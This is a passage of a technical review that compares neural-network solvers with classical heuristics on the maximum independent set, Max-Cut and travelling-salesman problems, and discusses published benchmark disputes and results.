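The last row comes from a calculation in statistical physics. Since simulated annealing gets within 1 per cent of it, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi argued that these graphs are too easy for telling good solvers from mediocre ones. They proposed testing on random regular graphs with d above 16, where the large independent sets fall into separate clusters and a search is more likely to get stuck. They also proposed that any new solver should at least beat the greedy rule.

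*Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms* (Boettcher, 2022) made a similar case about Max-Cut, the other problem in the original paper. On 3-regular graphs the network cut about 1.28n edges, over 90 per cent of an upper bound of 1.41n. But a random split already cuts 0.75n, so Boettcher measured each method by its improvement over a random split. On that scale the network was more than 15 per cent short of the estimated optimum. A simple local search, which flips randomly chosen nodes as long as each flip helps, did almost as well. Another 5n flips, including some that did not help, reduced its error to about 6 per cent.

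### What the replies answered

Schuetz and colleagues published a reply to each comment. In *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber, 2023), they switched the solver to a different type of graph layer, called GraphSAGE, and raised the penalty P from 2 to 10. At d = 3 the ratio rose to about 0.947, matching the greedy rule. At d = 5 a small gap remained, which they attributed to reusing the old settings. This answers the claim that the method must lose to the greedy rule on sparse graphs, but the method still falls well short of simulated annealing.

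They also found that much of the running time had come from an inefficient clean-up step. It checked for broken edges in time proportional to the square of the number of chosen nodes, though a single pass through the edges is enough. With that fixed, total time grew as n^0.8, against n^1.15 for the greedy rule, and Schuetz and colleagues concluded that their method scaled better.

However, a lower exponent does not by itself mean a shorter running time. Even if the fix left the greedy rule only 100 times faster at a million nodes, instead of 10,000 times, the network would not catch up until about 500 billion nodes, assuming both exponents held. The network's exponent of 0.8 cannot hold that far, because each training step has to process every node and edge. It is probably below 1 because smaller graphs do not keep the GPU fully busy.

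The replies' most general argument was that sparse graphs suit greedy methods and that the network does better on dense ones. Part of the evidence was a table of Max-Cut results on seven Gset graphs. Schuetz and colleagues called these graphs dense, but they are not, since their average degrees run from 2 to 20. A published tabu search found a larger cut than the network on all seven. The network's results were typically within about 1 per cent of the best known, but that percentage is the shortfall divided by the number of edges. On the 800-node graph G14, the network fell 38 edges short of the best cut, which is 0.8 per cent of all edges but 5 per cent of the amount by which the best cut exceeds a random split.

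The other evidence was the group's own work on graph colouring, where a version of the network beat greedy methods on dense graphs. In a later study, however, *Binarizing Physics-Inspired GNNs for Combinatorial Optimization*, Krutský, Šír and colleagues (2025) found that the performance of physics-inspired networks falls systematically as graphs become denser, and proposed changes to the training to counter this.

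On Max-Cut, GraphSAGE raised the network's result from 1.28n to about 1.337n, clearly better than Boettcher's basic local search. In their reply to Boettcher, Schuetz and colleagues accepted that the extended search was still about 2 per cent better. Neither reply includes a test on the proposed graphs with d above 16. Schuetz and colleagues correctly objected that real networks have hubs and other structure that random regular graphs lack, but their own large-scale tests had also used random regular graphs.

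### A theoretical limit, and where it applies

Gamarnik (2023), in *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks*, asked whether any network of this type could do much better on large random graphs. Each layer of a graph network passes information one edge further, so in a network with R layers (Schuetz and colleagues used two), the output for a node depends only on the nodes within R steps of it, regardless of layer size or training.

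When d is large, the maximum independent set of a random d-regular graph on n nodes contains about 2n(ln d)/d of them. Gamarnik proved that, in the limit of large d, a network whose depth does not grow with the graph finds an independent set at most half that size, which the random greedy algorithm already reaches.

The proof relies on the overlap gap property, under which any two independent sets larger than about 85 per cent of the maximum share either many nodes or few, never an intermediate number. If a local method could reliably find sets this large, it could be run twice with different random starting numbers, and the first run's numbers could then be changed into the second's a few nodes at a time. Each change would affect only the nearby part of the answer, so the overlap with the original set would shrink gradually and pass through the intermediate range. That is impossible, so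 no local method can reliably find sets this large. A more elaborate argument, using several sets at once, lowers the limit from 85 per cent to half.

Gamarnik sided with the critics on this basis, but the theorem does not explain their measurements. Lelarge, in *Graph Neural Networks and Maximum Independent Sets*, notes that at d = 4 a known local algorithm reaches at least 95 per cent of the maximum. Locality therefore does not prevent a network from doing much better than this one did at d = 3 and d = 5. At moderate degrees, networks can also find sets larger than n(ln d)/d, which is roughly the size the random greedy algorithm reaches. For 3,000 nodes and an average degree of 100, that formula gives 138 nodes, while the weakest learned solver that Wu and colleagues ran on such graphs averaged 171. Gamarnik acknowledges that the overlap gap property is hard to prove for small d, and that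 a more sophisticated network might beat the lowest-degree rule there. He also notes that the overlap gap probably does not exist for Max-Cut on ordinary graphs.

Lelarge raises a second limit, which does apply at small degrees. If all nodes start with the same input, a graph network gives every node of a regular graph the same output, for the same reason it gave every corner of the square 0.5. Schuetz and colleagues' method avoids this by giving nodes random starting numbers, but it is unclear whether such a network can imitate even the lowest-degree rule.

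### Nine solvers on the same graphs

The dispute concerned one network. Wu and colleagues tested a wider range of newer methods in a 2025 preprint and an April 2026 journal version. The figures here come from the journal version.

| Solver | How it finds a set | Largest graphs it handled (nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | Adds the lowest-degree node, one at a time | 300,000 |
| OnlineMIS and ReduMIS, the two versions of KaMIS | Greedy steps, local search and reductions | 3,000,000 |
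| iSCO | Samples random changes on a GPU, with annealing; no training | 10,000, if sparse |
| PCQO | Lowers a relaxed cost on a GPU; no training | 10,000 |
| LwD | Network adds several nodes per step | 3,000 |
| LTFT | Network adds one node per step | 3,000 |
| DIFUSCO | Diffusion model, trained on solved graphs | 3,000 |
| DiffUCO | Diffusion model, trained without solutions | 1,000 in training |

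A diffusion model refines random values in steps, here into a whole candidate set. The size limits come from the benchmark's time and memory budgets. The greedy rule's limit is also due to a slow Python script, since Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi ran the same rule on a million nodes without trouble. The original claim that neural networks could scale beyond the state of the art looks weak next to ReduMIS, which processed three million nodes on one processor thread.

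The study used four kinds of graphs. Erdős–Rényi graphs have edges placed uniformly at random, and those in the study had 100 to 10,000 nodes and average degrees of 10 to 3,000. Barabási–Albert graphs grow one node at a time, and new nodes tend to attach to well-connected ones. RB graphs are converted from random constraint problems, and researchers use them because they are hard. The real-world graphs came from the social network Reddit and from scientific collaborations. Each synthetic setting had eight test graphs. The learned solvers and the greedy rule each ran 20 times per graph and kept the best result, which helps the greedy rule because it breaks ties at random.

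These are some of the average set sizes:

| Graphs | Greedy | LTFT | DIFUSCO | DiffUCO | LwD | iSCO | ReduMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 100 nodes, degree 10 | 29.25 | 28.62 | 30.25 | 30.02 | 30.38 | 30.62 | 30.50 |
| Random, 1,000 nodes, degree 10 | 303.25 | 297.00 | 303.88 | 311.67 | 311.25 | 315.62 | 316.13 |
| Random, 3,000 nodes, degree 10 | 907.13 | 888.25 | 902.00 | 935.28 | 934.12 | 950.88 | 954.25 |
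| Random, 3,000 nodes, degree 100 | 183.63 | 184.00 | 171.38 | 194.07 | 190.75 | 200.38 | 201.50 |
| RB, 800 to 1,200 nodes | 39.16 | 38.32 | 36.22 | 38.91 | 32.55 | 41.53 | 42.95 |

On the smallest sparse graphs, the best learned solvers were within 1 per cent of ReduMIS. On graphs with 3,000 nodes and degree 100, the gap to ReduMIS was 3.7 per cent for DiffUCO, 8.7 per cent for LTFT and 14.9 per cent for DIFUSCO, against 8.9 per cent for the greedy rule. Two learned solvers, DiffUCO and LwD, beat the greedy rule there by a clear margin, even though DiffUCO's network had trained on graphs of 1,000 nodes and LwD had completed only 7,200 of its 20,000 training steps. On the large RB graphs, every learned solver did worse than the greedy rule.

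Almost all the methods, including the greedy rule, tied on the real-world graphs because these were either very sparse or very small. Few real collections have enough large, dense graphs to train on, so the results on harder graphs come from synthetic ones.

The greedy rule fails badly on some Barabási–Albert graphs. These graphs start from m nodes with no edges among them, which form a very large independent set when m is large. Later nodes attach to these m nodes and give them high degrees, so the greedy rule avoids them. With 1,000 nodes and m = 150, the greedy rule found 81.50 nodes and LTFT found 82.25, while LwD and ReduMIS found all 150. A learned solver can therefore pick up a pattern that the greedy rule is bound to miss.

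iSCO is informative in a different way. It uses a GPU but learns nothing, and it stayed within 1 per cent of ReduMIS in every row of the table except the last. The weak results of the learned solvers are therefore not a general weakness of GPU methods.

Some solvers may have done worse than they could have because they were not tuned. Wu and colleagues ran most of them with default settings, whereas researchers usually tune their own network and neglect the baseline. For example, PCQO averaged 170.38 in Wu and colleagues' preprint on the graphs with 3,000 nodes and degree 100, well below the greedy rule. In the journal version, after a revised search over settings, it averaged 185.63, slightly above the rule.

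### How KaMIS works

The two versions of KaMIS, ReduMIS and OnlineMIS, combine reduction rules, search and greedy selection in different proportions. ReduMIS first applies many reduction rules, then runs an evolutionary search on the remaining graph. This search keeps a pool of independent sets, combines them into new ones and improves them with local search. A greedy step then commits some nodes to the solution and deletes their neighbours, which often allows further reductions, and the cycle repeats. OnlineMIS uses only a simple reduction, so it finds a decent solution sooner on large graphs but usually ends with a slightly smaller set.

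The local search makes (1,2)-swaps, as in the six-node example, and a full pass over the set takes time proportional to the number of edges.

Wu and colleagues added this local search to the other solvers to see whether it explained the gap. At 3,000 nodes and degree 100, DIFUSCO gained 10.9 nodes and reached 182.25. LTFT and the greedy rule each reached 185.62, and LwD reached 191.50. All of them were still at least 10 nodes behind ReduMIS. Local search at the end is evidently less effective than a search that can keep revising its early choices. DIFUSCO also depends on KaMIS for its training solutions, which came from ReduMIS runs of up to an hour per graph.

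### Which nodes the solvers choose

LTFT and the greedy rule both add one node at a time and never remove one, so their choices are easy to compare. On random graphs with an average degree of at least 30, LTFT chose a node of the smallest available degree, as the greedy rule does, in more than 85 per cent of its steps in all but one setting. Where it did so less often, it scored worse than the greedy rule. The figure somewhat overstates the similarity, because several nodes often share the smallest degree and even random choices would sometimes match the rule. Even so, the network seems to have largely learned the greedy rule, which can be written in one line.

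Other solvers produce a set with no order to it. For these, Wu and colleagues introduced a method called serialization, which reconstructs an order from the finished set:

1. Among the nodes of the set, take the one with the smallest degree in the current graph.
2. Record whether any node outside the set has a smaller degree. If none does, the choice agrees with the greedy rule.
3. Delete the node and its neighbours, and repeat until the set is empty.

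In the six-node graph, the set {C, E} has 50 per cent agreement with the greedy rule. C has degree 2, the smallest in the graph, so the first choice agrees. Deleting C and its neighbours A and F leaves B, D and E, with E joined to both of the others. E now has degree 2 while B and D have degree 1, so the second choice disagrees. The greedy rule would have taken B and D instead and ended with three nodes.

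Wu and colleagues divided each order into thirds. The best solvers, ReduMIS, OnlineMIS, iSCO and LwD, often disagreed with the greedy rule in the first third and almost always agreed with it towards the end. DIFUSCO and PCQO disagreed throughout, which fits DIFUSCO's large gains from local search. LTFT agreed from the beginning. The pattern in the best solvers suggests that the greedy rule's mistakes come early, when its choices still shape the whole solution, and that a network would be most useful there. The evidence is a correlation, though, because the order is a reconstruction and ReduMIS did not choose its nodes that way.

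### Equal time, and the solvers of 2026

Wu and colleagues gave the classical solvers a 24-hour limit, but it hardly mattered at the sizes the learned solvers could handle. On graphs of up to 3,000 nodes, ReduMIS usually stopped by itself within an hour and never needed more than 75 minutes. An hour is still much longer than the seconds or minutes a trained network needs for one graph, so the benchmark does not show how well KaMIS would do in the same time.

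*Unsupervised Diffusion Solver for Combinatorial Optimization via Combinatorial Adjoint Matching* (Feng, Suresh and Yang, 2026) reports both independent-set sizes and running times. Its solver, CAM, is a diffusion model trained without solved examples, on a penalised cost like the one Schuetz and colleagues used. Once the model has produced a final set, the training procedure calculates how flipping each node would change the cost and uses those numbers to correct the model's flips at every earlier step. The times below are for each whole test set and exclude training.

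| Test graphs | KaMIS | Time | CAM | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RB, 200 to 300 nodes | 20.10 | 1.4 hours | 19.91 | 5 minutes |
| RB, 800 to 1,200 nodes | 43.15 | 2.1 hours | 41.25 | 7 minutes |
| Random, 700 to 800 nodes | 44.87 | 52 minutes | 44.16 | 55 seconds |
| Random, 9,000 to 11,000 nodes | 381.31 | 7.6 hours | 384.38 | 6 minutes |

KaMIS stayed ahead on three of the four sets, by 0.9 to 4.4 per cent. On the largest graphs, CAM beat KaMIS by 0.8 per cent in a small fraction of the time, using a network trained only on the 700-to-800-node graphs. In Wu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the learned solvers fell further behind as graphs grew. But KaMIS had 7.6 hours for the whole set of largest graphs, whereas Wu and colleagues gave it 24 hours for a single graph, so with a longer run it might have matched CAM.

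Feng and colleagues also retrained the older diffusion solvers, which provides a check on the default settings used in the earlier benchmark. On the larger RB graphs, their DiffUCO was 6.1 per cent behind KaMIS, compared with 9.4 per cent in Wu and colleagues' run, so more careful training closed about a third of the gap.

*Dual-GNN Multilevel Coarsening for Maximum Independent Set* (Chen and Li, 2026) limited ReduMIS's search to the solving time of its own method. That method uses neural networks for only two steps. One network scores groups of nodes for merging, and another picks up to three promising partial solutions within each group. A conventional search then combines the partial solutions, and a greedy step completes the set.

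On dense random graphs with 500 nodes and a 35 per cent chance of an edge between any two nodes, the method found independent sets averaging 19.20 nodes, against 19.12 for the time-limited ReduMIS and a true maximum of 19.30. On graphs with 2,000 nodes, it averaged 23.32 against 23.14. That lead is about two standard errors, and the leads at smaller sizes are less certain. ReduMIS was ahead on sparser graphs, averaging 91.56 against 90.20 at 500 nodes and a 5 per cent chance of an edge. It probably loses this lead on dense random graphs because they have no nodes with very few neighbours, which the best-known reductions need.

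Two older networks in the same test, which rely less on conventional search, found smaller sets than the greedy rule at 2,000 nodes (17.38 and 16.80 against 20.32). Replacing both of Chen and Li's own networks with hand-written scoring rules reduced the average set size at every graph size. Chen and Li ran ReduMIS only with a time limit, so it is unclear whether their method's small lead on dense graphs comes from better solutions or only from speed.

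## Learned heat maps for the travelling salesman problem

Chen and Li's independent-set solver used neural networks for two steps and a conventional search for the rest. Many solvers for the travelling salesman problem have divided the work similarly since 2021, and researchers have replaced each part, the neural networks and the search, to see what it contributes.

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits each of n cities once and returns to the start. Most tests use cities placed at random in a unit square. With 500 cities there are 124,750 possible edges, and the best tour uses 500 of them. A heat map estimates, for each pair of cities, the chance that the edge between them is in the best tour.

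A second stage has to turn the heat map into a single closed tour, because the map's highest entries may give one city three edges and another only one, or may form several separate loops.

### How a heat map guides the search

The usual second stage, which Fu, Qiu and Zha introduced in 2021, is a Monte Carlo tree search. Here it is a local search that improves complete tours, although the name comes from game-playing programs. Its basic move, called k-opt, deletes k edges and reconnects the pieces with k new ones. For example, in the tour A–B–C–D–E–F–A, a 2-opt move can delete A–B and D–E and add A–D and B–E, which gives A–D–C–B–E–F–A.

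Each edge from city i to city j has a weight W_ij, which starts at 100 times its heat-map entry. The search also counts how often it has selected the edge, Q_ij, and how many selections it has made in total, M. It chooses edges by their potential:

Z_ij = W_ij / Ω_i + α √( ln(M + 1) / (Q_ij + 1) )

Ω_i is the average weight of the edges at city i. The first term is large for edges with high weights, and the second is large for edges that the search has rarely tried. The setting α controls the balance between them. The search then runs as follows:

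1. Sample a starting tour with the help of the heat map, and improve it with 2-opt moves until none helps.
2. Start a k-opt move by deleting an edge, which leaves a loose end. Draw the city to connect it to from a short list of candidates, with probability proportional to the potential. The new connection forces the deletion of another edge, and the process repeats until the tour closes.
3. If the new length L′ is shorter than the old length L, keep the new tour and add β(exp((L − L′)/L) − 1) to the weight of each new edge.
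4. If the sampled moves bring no improvement, go back to step 1. When the time runs out, return the best tour found.

The heat map sets the starting weights, and the search gradually adjusts them. With β = 100, a move that shortens the tour by 1 per cent adds about 1 to the weight of each new edge.

The heat map is the only learned component here. The moves, restarts and update rule are hand-written, and the candidate lists can come from distances alone. The substitution test runs the same search with a different map.

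### A heat map made from distances

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran this test with a map they called SoftDist. It scores the edge between cities i and j by their distance d_ij:

Φ_ij = exp(−d_ij/τ) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik/τ)

The temperature τ sets how strongly the map favours short edges. Of the many values tried for 500 cities, τ = 0.0066 led the search to the shortest tours. It gives a city at distance 0.02 about 4.5 times the score of a city at distance 0.03. SoftDist is therefore a simple baseline with one parameter, fitted to the final tour length, whereas the networks train on a substitute goal because no gradient can pass back through the search.

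Xia and colleagues first ran every map with the same default search settings. These are the gaps in per cent:

| Heat map | Source of the map | 500 cities | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftDist | Distances and one fitted number | 1.44 | 2.20 | 3.13 |
| Att-GCN | Network trained on small solved tours | 1.64 | 2.37 | 3.80 |
| DIMES | Network trained by reinforcement learning | 1.77 | 2.44 | 3.23 |
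| UTSP | Network trained without solved tours | 3.41 | 4.40 | – |
| DIFUSCO | Diffusion model trained on solved tours | 0.51 | 1.18 | 2.77 |

SoftDist, a simple baseline, beat three of the four learned maps at every problem size those maps covered. DIFUSCO, the travelling-salesman version of the diffusion solver from the independent-set comparison, beat SoftDist but took much longer to produce its maps. Xia and colleagues concluded that a simple baseline "can outperform complex ML approaches in heatmap generation".

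They then repeated the test at the two smaller sizes with the search settings the UTSP team had used. Every map except DIFUSCO's gave shorter tours than before, in less than half the search time. They also added a map in which every entry had the same tiny value, so it carried no information. At 500 cities this map had a gap of 1.06 per cent, better than two of the learned maps, UTSP (1.09) and DIMES (1.26), but worse than SoftDist (1.03) and DIFUSCO (0.90). All the maps were now within 0.4 points of one another.

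### The objection about hardware and timing

Min, the lead author of UTSP, disputed the result in *Comment on paper* (2024). Min objected that Xia and colleagues had rerun every search on one processor but had not rerun the networks that produce the maps on common hardware, and that they had counted the time to save and load the maps for UTSP but not for SoftDist. Without saving and loading, Min put UTSP's time at 1,000 cities at 1 second for the maps plus 1.45 minutes for the search, against 1.44 minutes in total for SoftDist. UTSP's gap was 1.65 per cent and SoftDist's was 1.73, so UTSP gave better tours in almost the same time. Min also objected that Xia and colleagues had run a grid search for SoftDist's temperature but had tuned nothing for the other methods.

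The timing complaint is fair. Xia and colleagues listed 3.35 minutes as the time to make UTSP's maps, and if the true figure is 1 second, SoftDist has no useful speed advantage over UTSP. But such an error would not affect tour quality, because the search ran for practically the same time with every map.

Min's quality comparison also covers only one size and one group of settings. In the same table, SoftDist's gap at 500 cities is slightly smaller than UTSP's, 1.03 per cent against 1.09. Under the default settings, SoftDist's gap at 1,000 cities was half of UTSP's. In Min's example, UTSP leads SoftDist by 0.08 points and the empty map by only 0.20.

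SoftDist does not outperform learned heat maps in general, because the ranking changes with the search settings. However, its single fitted number does about as well as most of these networks. Using the default search settings for every map more than doubled UTSP's gap at 1,000 cities, from 1.65 to 4.40 per cent, so identical settings did not make the comparison fair. Testing Min's complaint about one-sided tuning therefore required a new experiment in which each map gets its own search settings.

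### Tuning the search for each map

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *Beyond the Heatmap*. They tuned six settings, including α, β, the largest k in a k-opt move, the length of the candidate lists, and whether those lists come from the heat map or from distances. For each heat map and problem size, they tried all 864 combinations on separate practice instances, then ran the test instances with the best one.

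The results depended heavily on the settings. At 10,000 cities, the same DIMES heat map gave a gap of 4.86 per cent with the best of 864 combinations of settings and 91.31 per cent with the worst. The candidate lists had the largest effect at this size, probably because long lists use up the search time before the search has improved much of the tour. A careful researcher would not choose the worst combination, but the default settings were often far from the best as well.

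For all five learned maps, the best settings found by tuning at 500 cities took the candidate lists from distances instead of the map. The network then influenced only the starting tours and the edge weights.

### A heat map from neighbour ranks

Pan and colleagues also built a very simple map, GT-Prior. They solved a set of random instances and counted how often the next city on the tour was the nearest neighbour of the current one, the second nearest, and so on. For 500 cities, the frequencies for the first five ranks were 0.440, 0.256, 0.133, 0.073 and 0.041. The next city was among the five nearest in 94 per cent of cases and among the ten nearest in more than 99 per cent.

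These numbers are enough to fill in a row of the map by hand. Suppose city A's five nearest neighbours are B, C, D, E and F, at distances 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06.

| Edge | Distance | Rank | Neighbour map | Starting weight | SoftDist, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.02 | 1 | 0.440 | 44.0 | 0.78 |
| A–C | 0.03 | 2 | 0.256 | 25.6 | 0.17 |
| A–D | 0.04 | 3 | 0.133 | 13.3 | 0.04 |
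| A–E | 0.05 | 4 | 0.073 | 7.3 | 0.01 |
| A–F | 0.06 | 5 | 0.041 | 4.1 | less than 0.01 |

The other 494 cities share the remaining 0.057. The row depends only on how the cities rank by distance, so moving B to a distance of 0.001 from A would leave it unchanged, while SoftDist would then put almost all its weight on A–B. The map can also be asymmetric. If A is B's fourth-nearest neighbour, the entry from B to A is 0.073.

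The neighbour map is a very small fitted model, so, like SoftTabu in the Max-Cut case, it is a simple baseline but a learned one. Pan and colleagues call it parameter-free and say that it needs no learning phase, but they counted its frequencies from 128 solved tours of 500 cities (64,000 steps) and published 24 numbers for that size. DIFUSCO is also trained on solved tours.

Very little is learned. The main frequencies differ by less than half a percentage point between 500, 1,000 and 10,000 cities, so anyone could copy a few numbers from the paper instead of solving tours to estimate them. The empty map is the only one with no fitted values, although its search settings were also tuned.

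### What each map added

With the search tuned for each map, the gaps in per cent were:

| Heat map | 500 cities | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (empty map) | 0.66 | 1.16 | 3.80 |
| SoftDist | 0.43 | 0.80 | 2.95 |
| Neighbour map | 0.50 | 0.85 | 2.14 |
| UTSP | 0.90 | 1.53 | – |
| Att-GCN | 0.69 | 1.09 | 3.03 |
| DIFUSCO | 0.33 | 0.53 | 2.37 |
| Fast-T2T | 0.12 | 0.65 | 4.22 |

At 500 cities, Fast-T2T, a newer network trained on solved tours, closed more than 80 per cent of the gap that the search left without a map. At 1,000 cities, DIFUSCO closed more than half of it. Both beat the neighbour map at these sizes, so the extra learning helped here. The older networks, UTSP and Att-GCN, were no better than the empty map at 500 cities. With a tuned search for both, UTSP also stayed well behind SoftDist, which settles the earlier dispute in SoftDist's favour.

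At 10,000 cities the neighbour map had the smallest gap, and Fast-T2T did worse than using no map. The neighbour map's lead over DIFUSCO disappeared when Pan and colleagues repeated the tuning with SMAC3, an automatic tool that tried only 50 combinations of settings but gave each one more search time at this size. The neighbour map then had a gap of 2.07 per cent and DIFUSCO 2.06, on a test set of 16 instances. SoftDist's gap rose from 2.95 to 4.97 per cent, so some of the differences between maps reflect the tuning method.

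Giving the maps to weaker searches shows how much the tree search hides. Pan and colleagues also tried a greedy method, which adds the best-scoring edges one at a time, and plain 2-opt. These are the gaps at 500 cities:

| Heat map | Greedy | 2-opt | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-T2T | 10.75 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| DIFUSCO | 14.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| SoftDist | 26.13 | 5.75 | 0.43 |
| Neighbour map | 55.27 | 5.99 | 0.50 |
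| Att-GCN | 85.63 | 5.27 | 0.69 |

Fast-T2T's lead over the neighbour map is 44.5 points with the greedy method, 5 points with 2-opt and 0.4 points with the tree search. Its map clearly contains far more information about the best tour than the neighbour map, but a strong search can find most of that information without it. Similarly, the network in the independent-set tree search helped only when the reductions and local search were off. *Unify ML4TSP* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recombined many networks and searches, and also found that better predictions generally gave better tours but that a stronger search reduced the benefit.

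Developers process the networks' raw output before the search uses it, so the learned maps are only partly the networks' work. At 10,000 cities, DIFUSCO builds a tour greedily from the network's output, improves it with 2-opt and uses the result to refine the map. With the default search settings, DIFUSCO's gap at this size was 2.69 per cent with the processing and 45.20 per cent without it. At 1,000 cities, the raw output gave better tours than the processed map, with a gap of 0.66 per cent against 1.07.

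### Maps on other sizes and layouts

A network's user may not have training data for the right size of problem. Pan and colleagues therefore took maps built for one size and used them on another:

| Heat map | 10,000 cities, built for 10,000 | 10,000 cities, built for 500 | 1,000 cities, built for 1,000 | 1,000 cities, built for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIMES | 3.05 | 4.29 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
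| DIFUSCO | 2.36 | 5.27 | 0.53 | 3.34 |
| Fast-T2T | 4.22 | 4.16 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| SoftDist | 2.94 | 3.90 | 0.80 | 74.24 |
| Neighbour map | 2.14 | 2.13 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The neighbour map hardly changed, because its frequencies are nearly the same at every size. DIFUSCO lost its advantage when its map was used on larger or smaller problems than it was built for. With a map built for 500 cities, it did worse on 10,000 cities than the search without a map.

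SoftDist's gap of 74.24 per cent at 1,000 cities, with a temperature chosen for 10,000, shows that a simple method is not necessarily robust. The temperature is a distance, and cities lie closer together when there are more of them, so a temperature chosen for 10,000 cities is too small at 1,000 and puts nearly all the weight on the nearest neighbour. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same temperature gave a gap of only 0.65 per cent at 500 cities. The tuned search for SoftDist took its candidate lists from the heat map at 1,000 cities but from distances at 500, so a poor map could probably do far more damage at 1,000.

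When cities were unevenly spread, the best method again depended on the number of cities. Fast-T2T still beat the neighbour map at 500 cities, and DIFUSCO still beat it at 1,000, but the neighbour map did much better than both at 10,000. With 10,000 clustered cities, the neighbour map's gap was 0.35 per cent, compared with 1.96 per cent for DIFUSCO.

The neighbour map did less well on TSPLIB, a collection that includes real-world instances. On the instances with 500 to 2,000 cities, using settings tuned on random cities, its average gap was 10.08 per cent, against 2.38 for DIFUSCO and 4.18 for Fast-T2T. On the instances with more than 2,000 cities, its gap was the smallest of the three, at 3.53 per cent against 5.68 for DIFUSCO and 6.81 for Fast-T2T. Pan and colleagues also report much smaller gaps after a grid search on each TSPLIB instance, but those are the best of 864 tries on the test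 instances themselves.

### The same maps with a different search

Heat maps can also be used with search methods other than the tree search. *HeatACO* (Lin, Mei and Zhang, 2026) paired four learned maps with ant colony optimisation, an older method with no trained parts. In each of 5,000 rounds, 32 simulated ants build tours by choosing each next city at random, favouring short edges and edges used in earlier good tours. Lin and colleagues ran the method with and without a map, using the same settings, hardware and random seeds, and repeated every run 30 times.

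| Method | 500 cities | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants without a map | 6.14 | 7.73 | 38.32 |
| Ants with DIFUSCO's map | 0.81 | 1.07 | 9.20 |
| Ants with 2-opt, without a map | 0.16 | 0.42 | 1.19 |
| Ants with 2-opt and DIFUSCO's map | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.49 |

Without local search, the map greatly improved the tours. With 2-opt applied to every tour, the map still helped at 500 and 1,000 cities but gave worse results on all 16 instances at 10,000 cities. The other two maps available at that size also gave worse results on every instance with 2-opt.

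Ant colony optimisation with 2-opt and no heat map (third row of the table) had a smaller gap than the tree search had with any of these learned maps, at all three sizes. It was also faster, taking 4 seconds per tour at 500 cities, 9 seconds at 1,000 and 2 minutes at 10,000, while the tree search took 50 seconds, 100 seconds and almost 17 minutes. It ran on only eight processor cores. Much of the effort to improve heat maps therefore went into guiding a search that was weaker than an established alternative.

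In the theoretical paper *TSP with Predictions*, Eliáš, Grandoni and colleagues (2026) accept that the tree search makes the network nearly useless, and they respond by proposing a lighter second stage that depends heavily on the map. It builds a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that connects all the cities, but counts the edges that the map predicts as having zero length. It then adds the shortest set of edges that pairs up the cities with an odd number of edges. This makes a closed walk through all the cities possible, and skipping repeat visits turns that walk into a tour.

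The resulting tour is on average at most 2η longer than the best tour. The map's error, η, is the sum over all edges of the difference between the edge's predicted probability and its true value of 0 or 1, multiplied by the edge's length. The guarantee links tour quality directly to map quality, which the tree search does not do. It is loose, because guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 per cent requires an error below half a per cent of the best tour's length.

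### Heat maps against LKH-3

LKH-3, by Keld Helsgaun, is the leading hand-written heuristic for this kind of problem. Like the tree search, it improves complete tours with k-opt moves, adapts its choice of edges as it runs and uses an ordinary processor. Xia and colleagues could therefore give both methods the same processor, number of threads and search time. Their score is LKH-3's gap divided by the heat-map method's gap, so 100 per cent would mean a tie and a lower score means LKH-3 did better.

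With the tree search, SoftDist scored 0.84 per cent at 500 cities, 4.17 at 1,000 and 29.88 at 10,000. DIFUSCO, the best of the learned maps, scored 2.39, 7.78 and 33.82. The score is LKH-3's gap divided by the method's gap, so it exaggerates the difference between them at small sizes, where LKH-3 comes close to the best tour and the score approaches zero. The scores imply that LKH-3's gaps were about 0.01, 0.09 and 0.9 per cent, against 1.44, 2.20 and 3.13 for SoftDist. The comparison also favours the learned methods because it leaves out the time their networks needed to make the maps. Min's objections do not affect this result, since UTSP scored 13 per cent at 1,000 cities even with its preferred search settings.

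Tuning narrowed the gap without closing it. Li, Ma and colleagues compared their best combination of a learned map and tree search with LKH-3 at 500 cities, where Concorde, an exact solver, provides the true optimum:

| Method | Gap | Time per tour |
|---|---|---|
| LKH-3, 500 trials | 0.322% | 0.7 s |
| LKH-3, 5,000 trials | 0.072% | 4.2 s |
| LKH-3, 50,000 trials | 0.014% | 26.3 s |
| Best learned map with tree search | 0.142% | 55.3 s |
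| Concorde | 0% | 18.7 s |

LKH-3 had half the learned method's optimality gap and took less than a tenth of the time. Concorde found a provably shortest tour in about a third of the learned method's time, so a heat map is unnecessary for a 500-city problem when a minute is available.

Published running times for LKH-3 at 10,000 cities differ widely. Pan and colleagues list 28.7 minutes per tour, and Lin and colleagues list 4.1 minutes. The tree search took almost 17 minutes, which is less than the first figure but about four times the second. Both papers use LKH-3's tour or an equally good one as the reference for quality, so the heat-map methods produce longer tours in either case. Determining whether the tree search or LKH-3 is faster requires a comparison on one machine, like Xia and colleagues'.

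### Neural solvers without the tree search

Even if a strong search makes the heat map redundant, removing the search shows what a network can do alone. Min and Gomes (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics*, trained a graph neural network that outputs a complete ordering of the cities in one pass. Training requires no solved tours because it minimizes a smoothed version of the tour length.

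The network's tours had gaps of 5.55 per cent at 100 cities, 9.18 at 200 and 13.30 at 500, and each took a few milliseconds or less on a GPU. The nearest-neighbour rule, which always goes to the closest unvisited city, had gaps of about 25 to 26 per cent. Min and Gomes present this as an answer to Angelini, Ricci-Tersenghi and Boettcher, who had found that graph networks lose to greedy rules. Like Schuetz and colleagues, they argue that those tests favoured greedy rules. They add that beating a greedy rule without any search means the network coordinates decisions across the whole problem.

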